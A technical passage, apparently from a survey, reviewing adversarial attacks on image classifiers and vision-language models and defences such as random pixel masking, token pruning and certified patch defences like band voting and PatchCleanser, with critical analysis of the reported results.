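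Salvatore and colleagues looked at a property that does differ between networks. For each class, they considered the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, whether or not a person would recognise them. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. They then measured the samples' dimension with the participation ratio, computed from the amounts of variation λ in the different directions:

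dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

This measure of dimension is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and D if it is equal in all D directions. It was about 10 for real photographs of one class, but about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class. Even for the most robust networks, it was about 250. Across the 18 networks, a lower dimension was associated with higher robust accuracy.

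Their explanation is that a set with nearly full dimension fills so much of the space that every image has part of the "cat" set nearby. They illustrate this with ellipsoids in a 3,072-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's own dimension rises from low to full.

However, the sampling method itself produces part of the correlation. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to the starting noise is enough to reach 90% confidence. The samples therefore stay close to the independent noise images they started from, which vary in every direction. A more robust network requires larger changes, which can make the samples more alike. So the high dimension may result from vulnerability as much as cause it.

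The most robust networks offer some evidence beyond the correlation. For a few classes with especially low dimension, samples that began as noise became recognisable as a horse, dog or deer. This suggests that these networks had learned patterns closer to the ones people use.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues give an exact definition of the easily reversed patterns to which they trace vulnerability. With labels y of −1 or +1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

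useful: average of y·f(x) is above zero

robustly useful: average of [min over allowed changes δ of y·f(x + δ)] is above zero

A brittle feature meets the condition for usefulness but not for robust usefulness.

To add a brittle feature to the checkerboard example, suppose the overall brightness matches the label in 95% of images, and each image contains a faint checkerboard, 0.01 in strength, whose sign always matches the label. If each pixel has random noise of about 0.1, the checkerboard alone gives the right label 84% of the time in an image of 100 pixels. In an image of 10,000 pixels it is almost always right, because the noise averages out. The most accurate classifier of large images will therefore rely on the checkerboard, and an attacker can reverse the checkerboard's sign by changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.01.

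Here redundancy does contribute to the vulnerability. The checkerboard repeats the same evidence about the label across thousands of pixels, which makes a very faint pattern reliable enough to learn. This is one argument for defences that drop most of the pixels, since a network given only 100 of them can't rely on the checkerboard as much.

Removing leftover weights from directions that the data never use doesn't affect clean accuracy, but giving up the checkerboard, a brittle feature, would reduce it from nearly 100% to 95%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points of clean accuracy, which fits the brittle-features explanation better. This evidence isn't decisive, because adversarial training is also a harder task, and the network may not have been large enough for it.

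Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation more directly on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the image as that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified 63% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The new network had learned something about real photographs from the alterations, so they could not have exploited only leftover weights in the original network.

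The offsets in Haldar and colleagues' model could pass this test. All images in a cluster share the same offset and the same label, so the offset helps to predict the label. It is also spread so thinly over the pixels that a small change to each pixel can overcome it. Haldar and colleagues call the corresponding weights dummy weights that act as extra biases, but the offsets fit the definition of brittle features. In this model, the dimension gap makes such patterns possible, and the classifier learns them because they predict the label.

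Real photographs may contain both kinds of weakness. Leftover weights in unused directions are one possible explanation for the adversarial images in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that don't directly exploit brittle features.

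## Training and testing on a random fraction of the pixels

If classifiers become fragile by adding up weak evidence from thousands of pixels, giving them far fewer pixels should make them harder to fool. In 2019, Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on images with most of the colour values missing, and randomly dropped values from every image the networks classified. This is probably the most direct test of the claim that less redundancy makes classifiers more robust.

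### Why fewer pixels might help

Hosseini and colleagues start from an analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a simple classifier ignore weakly predictive inputs and keep a few strong ones. In photographs, no fixed set of pixels can serve as the strong inputs, because the object may be anywhere. Hosseini and colleagues therefore look for pixels that add information to one another. A pixel's neighbours mostly repeat its information, while a distant pixel is more likely to add something new. A sparse random sample drops many of these near-copies and keeps pixels that each contribute.

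However, a pixel that contributes more isn't harder to alter. In the earlier example of identical pixels whose average gives the label, an attacker has to move each pixel by 0.5 whether the classifier receives all of them or a tenth. Dropping pixels should help more against faint patterns such as the checkerboard, which predict the label reliably only when many pixels are combined.

### The mask and its cost in accuracy

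The mask M has one entry for each colour value of the image X. Each entry is 0 with probability r, the mask ratio, and 1 otherwise, independently of the rest (a Bernoulli variable). The network receives

X′ = M ⊙ X

The mask drops each pixel's three colour values separately, so a pixel can lose its red value and keep its green one. At a mask ratio of 90%, about 27% of the pixels keep at least one colour. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a dropped value, which is set to 0, becomes a medium level rather than black. Training uses a new mask for every image in every pass through the data.

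On CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, a convolutional network with 110 layers, scored 93.9% on complete images and 81.1% when trained and tested with 90% of the values missing. Shallower networks lost more accuracy, scoring 79.4% with 56 layers and 75.2% with 20. When the mask ratio varied at random between 0 and 100% during training, ResNet-110 reached 83.0% on images with 90% of the values missing, so training on some fuller images apparently helps the network classify sparse ones. On a dataset of German traffic signs, dropping 90% of the values lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

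Hosseini and colleagues also mapped the size of the gradient at each input value, a common way to show which pixels a network is using. For sparse images, most of the large gradients were at dropped values. The network would react to nonzero values there, but the mask sets them to zero whatever the attacker does. The map therefore shows where the network is sensitive rather than which pixels contributed to its output, and an attacker who followed it would waste effort on changes that the mask erases.

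### How to attack a classifier that draws random masks

An attacker can compute the gradient for one mask, but the classifier will draw a different one. The attacker therefore looks for a change δ that works for the average mask:

maximise over allowed δ: average over M of ℓ((X + δ) ⊙ M, y)

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each step of the attack goes like this:

1. Draw K random masks and apply each to the current image.
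2. For each masked image, compute the gradient of the loss, keeping only the entries for values that the mask left visible.
3. Average the K gradients, take a PGD step in that direction, and pull the image back within the budget.

Athalye and colleagues call this *expectation over transformation*. The precision of the average depends on K and on how much the gradients vary, not on the number of possible masks, so the attacker doesn't have to try them all.

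Hosseini and colleagues used K = 10. They ran targeted and untargeted attacks with two loss functions and reported whichever attack worked best. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change up to 3% of the pixels (L0), make a change with an L2 norm of up to 1, or change each value by up to 16/255. If the last two budgets refer to a scale from −1 to 1, they equal the usual 0.5 and 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. For traffic signs, the L0 budget was the same and the other two were twice as large.

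Robust accuracy rose with the mask ratio under all three budgets. The paper plots the gains but does not give the numbers. Its largest claim is that, at high mask ratios, accuracy under the L0 attack was about equal to clean accuracy when the defence averaged its output over ten masks and rejected uncertain inputs.

Ten masks are probably too few for the attacker. When 90% of the values are missing, each value has a 35% chance of being hidden in all ten masks, so the attack has no information about a third of the image at that step. For another 39% of the values, the estimate comes from a single mask. With 100 masks, practically every value would be visible at least once, and about ten times on average. A long attack that draws new masks at every step partly makes up for this, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps. Repeating the attack with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 masks would show where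 robust accuracy stops falling.

### Three possible causes of the gain

The networks may have become more robust because they had fewer redundant pixels to rely on. A suitable test would draw one mask, use it for all training and test images, and tell the attacker what it is. Any remaining gain over an ordinary network couldn't come from hiding the mask. An L-infinity budget is best for this test, because an attacker who knows the mask can use an entire L0 or L2 budget on the visible pixels, and so make a larger change relative to the input. A second network could be trained on a solid block with the same number of pixels. The block is much more redundant than a scattered sample, so if redundancy reduces robustness, the network trained on scattered pixels should be more robust.

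The gain could also come from hiding the mask. Hosseini and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker when the attacker has to spread the budget over all the pixels. An experiment could measure this effect by attacking the same randomly masked network with each mask either hidden from the attacker or revealed before the attack. The difference in robustness would be the contribution of secrecy. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) relies on secrecy more openly. It defends transformers by adding a few secret learned vectors to the network's input, which protect against attacks computed without them. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might be able to train similar vectors and use them in a better attack.

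The defence also gained robustness by rejecting inputs when the network's output was too uncertain, as measured by its entropy. With ten classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 3.3 bits when all classes are equally likely. Hosseini and colleagues rejected inputs whose entropy was above a threshold, set so that clean accuracy fell by one point. In their plots of the L0 results, rejection raised robust accuracy by more than one point. A fair comparison would give an ordinary network the same option, and would use an attack that tries to make the wrong answer confident enough to avoid rejection. Hosseini and colleagues describe rejection only for the L0 attacks, so it probably doesn't explain the gains under L2 and L-infinity.

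### Fixed masks inside the network

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Random Mask*, came close to the test with a fixed, known mask. They drew the masks before training and never changed them, so an attacker has no randomness to average over. But the masks remove values from the outputs of the network's early convolutional layers rather than from the image.

The table gives the share of attacks on CIFAR-10 images that each ResNet-18 resisted. The attacker computed the transferred attack on a different network (black-box) and the other attacks on the defended network itself, including its masks (white-box).

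| Early-layer values removed | Clean accuracy | Transferred PGD, 16/255 | White-box PGD, 2/255 | White-box PGD, 4/255 | White-box PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 3.0% | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 26.5% | 42.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 91.8% | 47.8% | 49.3% | 19.9% | 3.3% |

Masking helped against small white-box attacks, but the gain almost disappeared at the usual budget of 8/255. That attack took only ten steps, so a longer one could lower accuracy further. The paper's headline result is 90.3% accuracy against a transferred attack at 8/255, compared with 86.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Luo and colleagues removed 85% of the values for that comparison, and they give no white-box results at that ratio.

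They also tested whether keeping the masks secret helps. A one-step attack computed on one network with 70% of the values removed failed on 23.3% of images against a second network with the same masks but different starting weights. When the second network had different masks, the attack failed on 23.5%. Secrecy made almost no difference, at least for masks that stay fixed. Hosseini's classifier draws a new mask for each input, so this result doesn't show how much secrecy contributed there.

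Random Mask doesn't isolate the effect of pixel redundancy either. Each channel of a layer has its own mask, so a pixel that one filter misses usually reaches another. Luo and colleagues also tried using one mask for all the channels of a layer, which removed more of the image. With half of the values removed, sharing the mask raised resistance to the transferred attack from 26.5% to 44.0%. With 90% removed, however, it lowered resistance from 83.1% to 50.4% and clean accuracy from 87.7% to 74.3%.

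Their explanation is that masked filters respond to how features are arranged, so an altered patch that resembles a monkey's face has less effect if the rest of the monkey is missing. To test this, they took ImageNet photographs that both an ordinary network and a masked one had classified with over 99% confidence, cut them into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces. The ordinary network classified 82.7% of the shuffled photographs correctly and the masked one 64.0%. The masked network's lower accuracy supports their view that it relies more on arrangement.

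### Voting over masked copies

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, blacked out squares of the image instead of single values, citing the success of masked autoencoders as evidence that images are redundant enough for this. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with squares of 8 by 8 pixels and tested it with squares of 4 by 4, each masked with a probability of 75%. The network classified 20 masked copies of each image, and they took the most common answer. Voting restored most of the lost accuracy, raising it from 75.9% with one masked copy to 83.0% with seven, compared with 84.2% for the original network on complete images.

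Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.015, or about 4/255, the defence had an accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 2.3% for the same network without masking at test time. But Xu and colleagues computed the attack using the network's weights without masking, so the result mainly shows that this attack doesn't carry over to masked images. Accuracy under attack rose from 49.6% to 85.6% as the mask ratio increased from a third to four fifths, perhaps only because heavily masked images are less like the unmasked images used to compute the attack.

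The scores are also hard to compare with other measurements, because Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. The defence scored higher under several attacks than it did on clean images (82.7%).

They reason that masking three quarters of an image removes about three quarters of the perturbation. But masking also removes three quarters of the picture, so the same share of the remaining pixels is altered. They showed that removing at least 60% of a perturbation weakens most attacks considerably, but in that experiment they kept the whole picture.

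Xu and colleagues suggest that random masks may withstand adaptive attacks because the number of possible masks grows exponentially with the number of squares, but they leave testing this to future work. An attacker can avoid considering every mask by averaging gradients over a sample of them. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) had already used adaptive attacks against ensembles of transformed images and found that such defences don't provide the expected robustness.

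### Stacking noisy copies at several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave the network several versions of each image at different resolutions, rather than a fraction of its pixels. They shrank each CIFAR-10 image to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarged the results to the original 32, and stacked them with a full-size copy. They also added random noise to each copy, shifted it by up to three pixels, and slightly changed its contrast and colour. The network classified the whole stack at once.

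A fine checkerboard disappears from the smaller copies, because shrinking averages its light and dark squares. An attacker needs a change that also has coarse structure to fool the network at every scale. Fort and Lakshminarayanan say the design can be seen as reducing the input dimension open to the attacker, which would help if the dimension gap makes networks vulnerable. But the stack still includes the full-size copy, so every original pixel value can affect the output.

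The defence also combines predictions from several layers of the network, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the middle layers predicting "dog". A rule called CrossMax first rescales the layers' scores so that no single layer or class dominates. It then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that one layer's wrong prediction can't decide the result. Without adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Those figures were close to or above the best on RobustBench.

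Jie Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it with existing methods. In the table, each row below PGD adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
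| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The large drop from replacing CrossMax shows that it had been hiding useful gradients. When the attacker pushes up the third-highest score, another layer can take third place, so the direction of attack keeps changing. The random noise and shifts also made the loss surface very jagged. When Jie Zhang and colleagues held them fixed, the surface became much smoother. They also found that averaging over enough random draws was crucial, but that using more than 100 gave no consistent improvement. That figure comes from a different defence, but it is another reason to doubt that ten masks were enough in the pixel-dropping experiment.

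In another check, which didn't require a better attack, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then ran the original evaluation's attack. The attack found one in only 60% of cases, so its failures elsewhere were weak evidence of robustness. Attacks also need to be checked for bugs. In an earlier version of the evaluation, Fort found a bug that made the perturbations up to ten times too large.

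The corrected results use only 100 test images, but the gap between 62% and 11% is far too wide to be due to chance. The remaining 11% may be a real benefit of the multi-resolution input, since ordinary networks score close to zero against perturbations of this size, but Jie Zhang and colleagues didn't test that input separately from the rest of the defence. Their results also undercut Fort and Lakshminarayanan's hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people, because some of the successful perturbations looked like the target class even though the network was easy to fool.

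### Pruning redundant tokens

Many current systems remove redundant image content to save computation rather than to resist attacks. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, converts each image patch into a vector called a token and processes these with the words of the question. Pruning discards the tokens that seem least useful. Unlike random masking, what *MOAT* (2026) calls dynamic pruning chooses tokens based on the content of the image, so an attacker may be able to influence the choice.

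Xiaomei Zhang, Yanjun Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, found that pruning tokens makes the models more fragile. They studied methods that rank tokens by how much attention they receive from the question's words and keep only the top share. Even random noise lowered accuracy more in pruned models than in unpruned ones, and the drop grew as the models kept fewer tokens.

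Noise might lower accuracy by corrupting the tokens or by changing which ones the model keeps. To separate these effects, Xiaomei Zhang and colleagues gave the model a noisy image but made it keep the tokens it would have chosen for the clean one. Accuracy returned almost to its clean level, so most of the loss came from the change in which tokens the model kept.

They then built an attack that alters only the least important patches, so that they rise in the ranking and displace the patches needed for the answer. Pruning then removes evidence that the complete model can still use. For models that the attacker can't inspect, they added an uninformative border to the picture and altered it so that pruning kept the border.

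They measured the effect of pruning by subtracting the share of clean accuracy that the pruned model kept under attack from the share that the complete model kept. The difference averaged 47.61 points for their attack and 2.36 for the baseline attacks. An attack that ruined both models equally would score zero, so the low baseline figure doesn't mean that the baseline attacks are harmless. The noise experiment is better evidence that pruning itself adds a weakness, because the noise wasn't designed to exploit it.

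*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion, using a different pruning rule called OOD-VTP. Its tests include an adaptive attack that uses gradients through the complete rule, and CAGE, which targets the tokens likely to survive pruning, according to *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026). The OOD-VTP paper also finds that pruning can disrupt attacks computed on another model, as Random Mask did. The two positions are compatible if the effect depends on how the rule selects tokens. Pruning removes part of the attack when the rule discards altered patches, but an attacker who can steer the rule can make it discard information the model needs.

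*Prune-and-Merge* (Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) combined token pruning with the merging of similar tokens in ViT and DeiT image classifiers, and found that predictions stayed stable under common image transformations. Such transformations aren't chosen to disturb the selection of tokens, so this result doesn't show that predictions would stay stable against an attacker who targets that selection.

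## Altered patches and guarantees from voting over partial views

The attack on pruned models worked by increasing the attention to unimportant patches. An unpruned vision transformer has a similar weakness. It usually classifies an image correctly even with half of the image missing, but an attacker who alters a single patch can often change the label.

### The effect of altering one patch

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with the same recipe so that differences in training couldn't explain the results. They ran two tests on ImageNet photographs that both networks classified correctly. In the first, they applied severe natural corruptions, such as noise or blur, to randomly chosen patches. In the second, they replaced one to four patches with patterns computed to make the network misclassify the photograph,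 with no limit on how much each pixel could change. The table gives the share of photographs that each network then misclassified.

| Network | 96 of 196 patches corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial patches | 4 adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |

An adversarial patch covering 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-small more often than corrupting the whole image did. The transformer was more robust to random damage than the network it was compared with, but less robust to an adversarial patch.

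In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked published versions of the same two designs and did more damage. They chose the patch that received the most attention in the network's fifth layer and adjusted its pixels over 250 steps. Accuracy fell to 6.25% for DeiT-small (DeiT-S in the paper) and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Attacking a random patch instead was almost as effective against the transformer, reducing its accuracy to 7.41%. Gu and colleagues likewise found that transformers were about equally vulnerable at every position, even when the object was in the centre of the picture, while ResNets were most vulnerable in the centre.

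The transformer, DeiT-S, did better than ResNet-50 in Fu's experiments when the changes were small or spread across the image. When each value in one patch could change by at most 8/255, DeiT-S scored 66.83% and ResNet-50 scored 51.16%. When the attacker could instead change 0.5% of the pixels, about as many as one patch contains, and spread them over the whole image, DeiT-S scored 3.57% and ResNet-50 scored 0.16%. ResNet-50 did better when those pixels were all in one patch, scoring 24.00% compared with 7.89% for DeiT-S.

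The result for faint changes may depend on training. Gu and colleagues also tested smaller networks by altering a single patch too slightly to notice. This fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images but ResNet-18 on only 2.9%. Gu and colleagues trained both networks the same way, whereas Fu and colleagues used published models with different training recipes.

These attacks assume that someone can edit the image file. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, designed patches that could be printed on clothing and tested them digitally, with simulated creases, on four transformers that detect whether a picture contains a person. The patches made the networks miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. But they covered 30% to 60% of the picture, so they may have hidden much of the person as well as misleading the network. Cools and colleagues leave a comparison with patches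 of random noise to future work, so their results can't separate the two effects.

They suggest that pretraining on more data helps, because the network pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet was the hardest to fool. This is weak evidence, since they optimised one patch for each network and used a different number of steps each time.

### Why a missing patch is less harmful than an altered one

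In every layer of a transformer, the vector for patch i becomes a weighted sum of the vectors for all the patches. Leaving out some learned matrices, Gu and colleagues write it as

new xᵢ = sum over j of αᵢⱼxⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / (sum over all patches l of exp(Zᵢₗ))

The score Zᵢⱼ depends on the contents of patches i and j, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from patch i to patch j. If patch k is missing, its term drops out of both sums. This divides every other weight by 1 − αᵢₖ, so the remaining patches keep their relative weights.

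An altered patch stays in both sums. Its content determines the vector xₖ that it adds and the scores Zᵢₖ, which set its weight in the sum for every other patch. Suppose all 196 patches have a score of 0, so each has a weight of 0.5%. If an attacker raises the score of one patch to 6, its weight becomes e⁶/(e⁶ + 195), or about 67%. In the next layer, the vector of every patch that attended to the altered one contains part of the attacker's pattern, even if that patch's own pixels were unchanged.

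Several experiments by Gu and colleagues support this account. The Swin transformer, which computes attention only within small windows, was about as robust to an adversarial patch as convolutional networks. Mixer, which also divides the image into patches but has no attention, was fooled on 31.36% of images, close to ResNet-50's 30.6%. Gu and colleagues also divided all the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before computing the weights, which made DeiT more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would cut the altered patch's weight from 67% to 9%.

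Their analysis assumes that the altered patch takes nearly all of the attention, but their measurements suggest that an attack needs much less. They measured how strongly the output depended on each pixel. In DeiT-small, the adversarial patch accounted for about 2% of the total, which is four times its share of the area. Fu and colleagues found that also rewarding the attack for attracting attention lowered DeiT-B's accuracy only from 22.12% to 18.95%. An attack that aims only for a wrong label apparently attracts most of the attention it needs anyway.

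Convolutional networks fail for a related reason. ResNet-50 averages its final features with equal weights, so an altered patch can't get a larger weight, but it can produce very large values. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) altered a patch covering 3% of the pixels, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet images. The share of local features that would give a wrong label by themselves rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%, so the attack relied partly on a few extreme values outweighing the rest. The patch affected so many features because each one depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the image.

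### A guarantee from counting votes

A classifier can limit the influence of an altered patch by classifying many partial views of the image separately and giving each view one vote. The patch can change only the votes of views that overlap it, and making its pixels more extreme does not give those votes more weight.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, turned this into a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the prediction on a given image. Their views are vertical bands of width b, one starting at each of the image's w columns, and bands that run past the right edge continue on the left. A network classifies each band, and the class with the most of the w votes is the prediction.

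Suppose a patch of width m occupies columns i to i + m − 1. A band that starts at column x covers columns x to x + b − 1. The two overlap only if x lies between i − b + 1 and i + m − 1, which leaves

t = m + b − 1

possible starting columns. The attacker can therefore change at most t votes. In the worst case, all of them move from the leading class A to the same rival B, so A loses t votes and B gains t. The lead shrinks by at most 2t, and the label is certain to stay the same if

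votes for A − votes for B > 2t

for every rival B. If the lead is exactly 2t, the attack can at most produce a tie. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in the list, so A is still safe against classes that come after it.

With 224 columns, bands 19 columns wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, t is 50, and the lead must exceed 100. Suppose A has 170 votes, B has 40, and other classes have the remaining 14. The worst attack moves 50 votes from A to B, which leaves A ahead by 120 to 90, so the label is certified. If the count is 150 to 60, the same attack leaves A behind by 100 to 110, so the label is not certified.

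An image without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable. To close the lead of 90 in the second case, the attacker would need at least 40 of the 50 bands that touch the patch to have voted for A. The attacker would also need a single pattern that makes at least 40 of the 50 switch to B, even though many of the bands show different slices of the pattern. The certification method assumes such a pattern could exist and doesn't check whether one does.

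The proof holds for any patch contents, even if the attacker knows everything about the network. It also covers patches of any height, because the bands run from top to bottom. A certified image keeps its label under any change confined to 32 neighbouring columns, so the rest of the image is a strict sufficient subset in the sense used earlier.

Label redundancy makes the lead possible. A certificate in this example requires at least 101 of the 224 bands to give the right label, and each band shows only 8.5% of the image. The small bird in a plain sky would not get a certificate if its two-by-two block of patches held all of the evidence for the label, because a bird 32 pixels wide appears in at most 50 bands. It should not get one, since a 32-pixel patch could cover the whole bird.

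Levine and Feizi let the network vote for every class that scores above a threshold, which may be none or several. On MNIST digits, this raised certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies, from 22.20% to 53.22%. Many bands of a digit image are entirely black, and requiring a vote from each of them adds wrong votes. On CIFAR-10, where almost every band shows something, the gain was less than one percentage point.

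For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the final test gave these results:

| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 57.6% |

Digits are easier to classify than photographs, but fewer of them received certificates. The digit images are slightly smaller, so the patch covers a larger share of each one, and a narrow slice of a digit often fits several digits. Clean accuracy therefore isn't a good guide to how widely the evidence for a label is spread across an image.

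Wider bands give more accurate votes, but a patch touches more of them. On CIFAR-10, a width of four columns worked best for patches of different sizes. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. An m by m patch touches (m + s − 1)² of the possible s by s blocks. The patch may touch a smaller share of blocks than of bands with the same number of pixels, but the network was less accurate on blocks, and bands gave better certificates.

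On ImageNet, against a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, the method had a clean accuracy of 44.6% and a certified accuracy of 13.9%. An earlier defence without a proof had seemed much stronger until an attack designed for it cut its accuracy to 14%. A better attack could reduce the earlier defence's accuracy further, but no patch of 42 by 42 pixels can push the certified method's accuracy below 13.9%.

### Random pixels and sparse changes

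An attacker with an L0 budget can change pixels anywhere in the image, so scattered changes easily defeat a defense that uses bands. In the example, twelve altered pixels spaced no more than 19 columns apart are enough to touch every band. Defending against this attacker requires views that are hard to hit with scattered changes.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, had used views that consist of k pixels chosen at random, with the rest of the image removed. If the image has N pixels and the attacker alters ρ of them, the probability that a view contains at least one altered pixel is

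Δ = 1 − C(N − ρ, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of N. The formula doesn't depend on which pixels the attacker picks, because every pixel is equally likely to appear in a view. An attack can change the label of at most a share Δ of the views. If the leading class has more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, it keeps more than half of them after any such attack.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If each view contains 2,000 of them, it misses any particular pixel with probability 0.96. The probability that it misses all of 16 altered pixels is about 0.96¹⁶, or 0.52, so Δ is about 0.48. The leading class therefore needs about 98% of the votes. With 17 altered pixels, it would need 99.9%. With 18, Δ exceeds 0.5, so even a unanimous vote can't provide a certificate.

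The experiments on random removal suggest that a network can often classify an image from a random 4% of its pixels, but it is much harder for the network to give nearly all such samples the same label. Smaller views would include altered pixels less often, but they would also be harder to classify. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 16 pixels.

For MNIST, the median certificate covered 8 altered pixels, while the tested attacks had to change a median of 31 to fool the classifier. The smallest successful change for a typical digit probably lies between those figures, because the certificate assumes that every view with an altered pixel changes its vote, and the attacks may have missed better choices of pixels.

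There are too many possible views to count every vote. Even for an MNIST digit, there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels. Levine and Feizi therefore estimate the vote shares from a random sample of views and certify an image only if the leading class passes the threshold with high statistical confidence. Band voting avoids this uncertainty because a network can classify all 224 bands.

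Random pixels are also a poor defence against patches. Because they are scattered, they give a good overview of a picture, but a random view of 2,000 pixels is practically certain to include some of the 1,024 in a 32-by-32 patch. Only 22% of the bands touch the patch.

### Faster and more accurate voting

PatchGuard obtains its local votes from a single run of a convolutional network. Xiang and colleagues use networks whose final features each depend on a small region of the image, such as 17 by 17 pixels, so a patch can affect only a limited number of features. They find and remove local features with suspiciously large values, then add up the remaining evidence for each class. An attacker therefore has to keep the patch's values small to avoid removal, which makes it hard to outweigh the rest of the image. Where the remaining evidence is strong enough, they can prove that the patch can't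 cause a misclassification. Xiang and colleagues also show that band voting is a special case of their framework.

The small regions limit clean accuracy because the network doesn't use the arrangement of distant parts of the object. In 2022, Salman and colleagues introduced the smoothed vision transformer (Smoothed ViT), which keeps the vertical bands but classifies them with a transformer that can skip the patches outside the band. A band of 19 pixel columns overlaps at most three of the 14 columns of patches, so the transformer processes at most 42 of the 196 patches. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) credits this combination with much better certificates, less computation and no substantial loss of standard accuracy.

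Transformers' tolerance for missing patches is useful here because each vote comes from an image with most of its patches missing. Their weakness to altered patches matters less, since an adversarial patch can take over the attention only within the bands that contain it, and the certificate already counts all of those bands as lost.

### Testing labels with two masks

Band voting asks the network to recognise an object from a small part of the image. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, does the reverse and hides a small part at a time. It works with any classifier:

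1. Choose a set of masks such that any patch of the expected size lies completely under at least one of them.
2. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each masked image with a minority label and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

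The guarantee applies to images that the network labels correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the mask that covers the patch makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask. The network therefore labels the masked image correctly, and still does so when any second mask is added.

A mask can produce a wrong label only if it leaves part of the patch visible. Adding C as the second mask hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the test in step 3. If the wrong label has the majority, the correct label from the image under C is in the minority and passes the test. If the correct label has the majority, no minority label passes, and step 4 returns the correct label.

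The second mask is needed because a network that classifies an image correctly under each mask alone can still misclassify it when a region is repainted. A set of 36 masks gives only 630 different pairs, so a computer can test them all.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) give ImageNet results for several of these methods, all with a patch covering about 2% of the image, or 32 by 32 pixels. The last two rows are the methods these papers propose. PatchCURE is a more efficient method related to PatchCleanser.

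| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting, convolutional network | 44.4% | 14.0% | Lyu and colleagues |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | Lyu and colleagues |
| Smoothed ViT | 69.3% | 38.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | Lyu and colleagues |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
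| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) | Lyu and colleagues |

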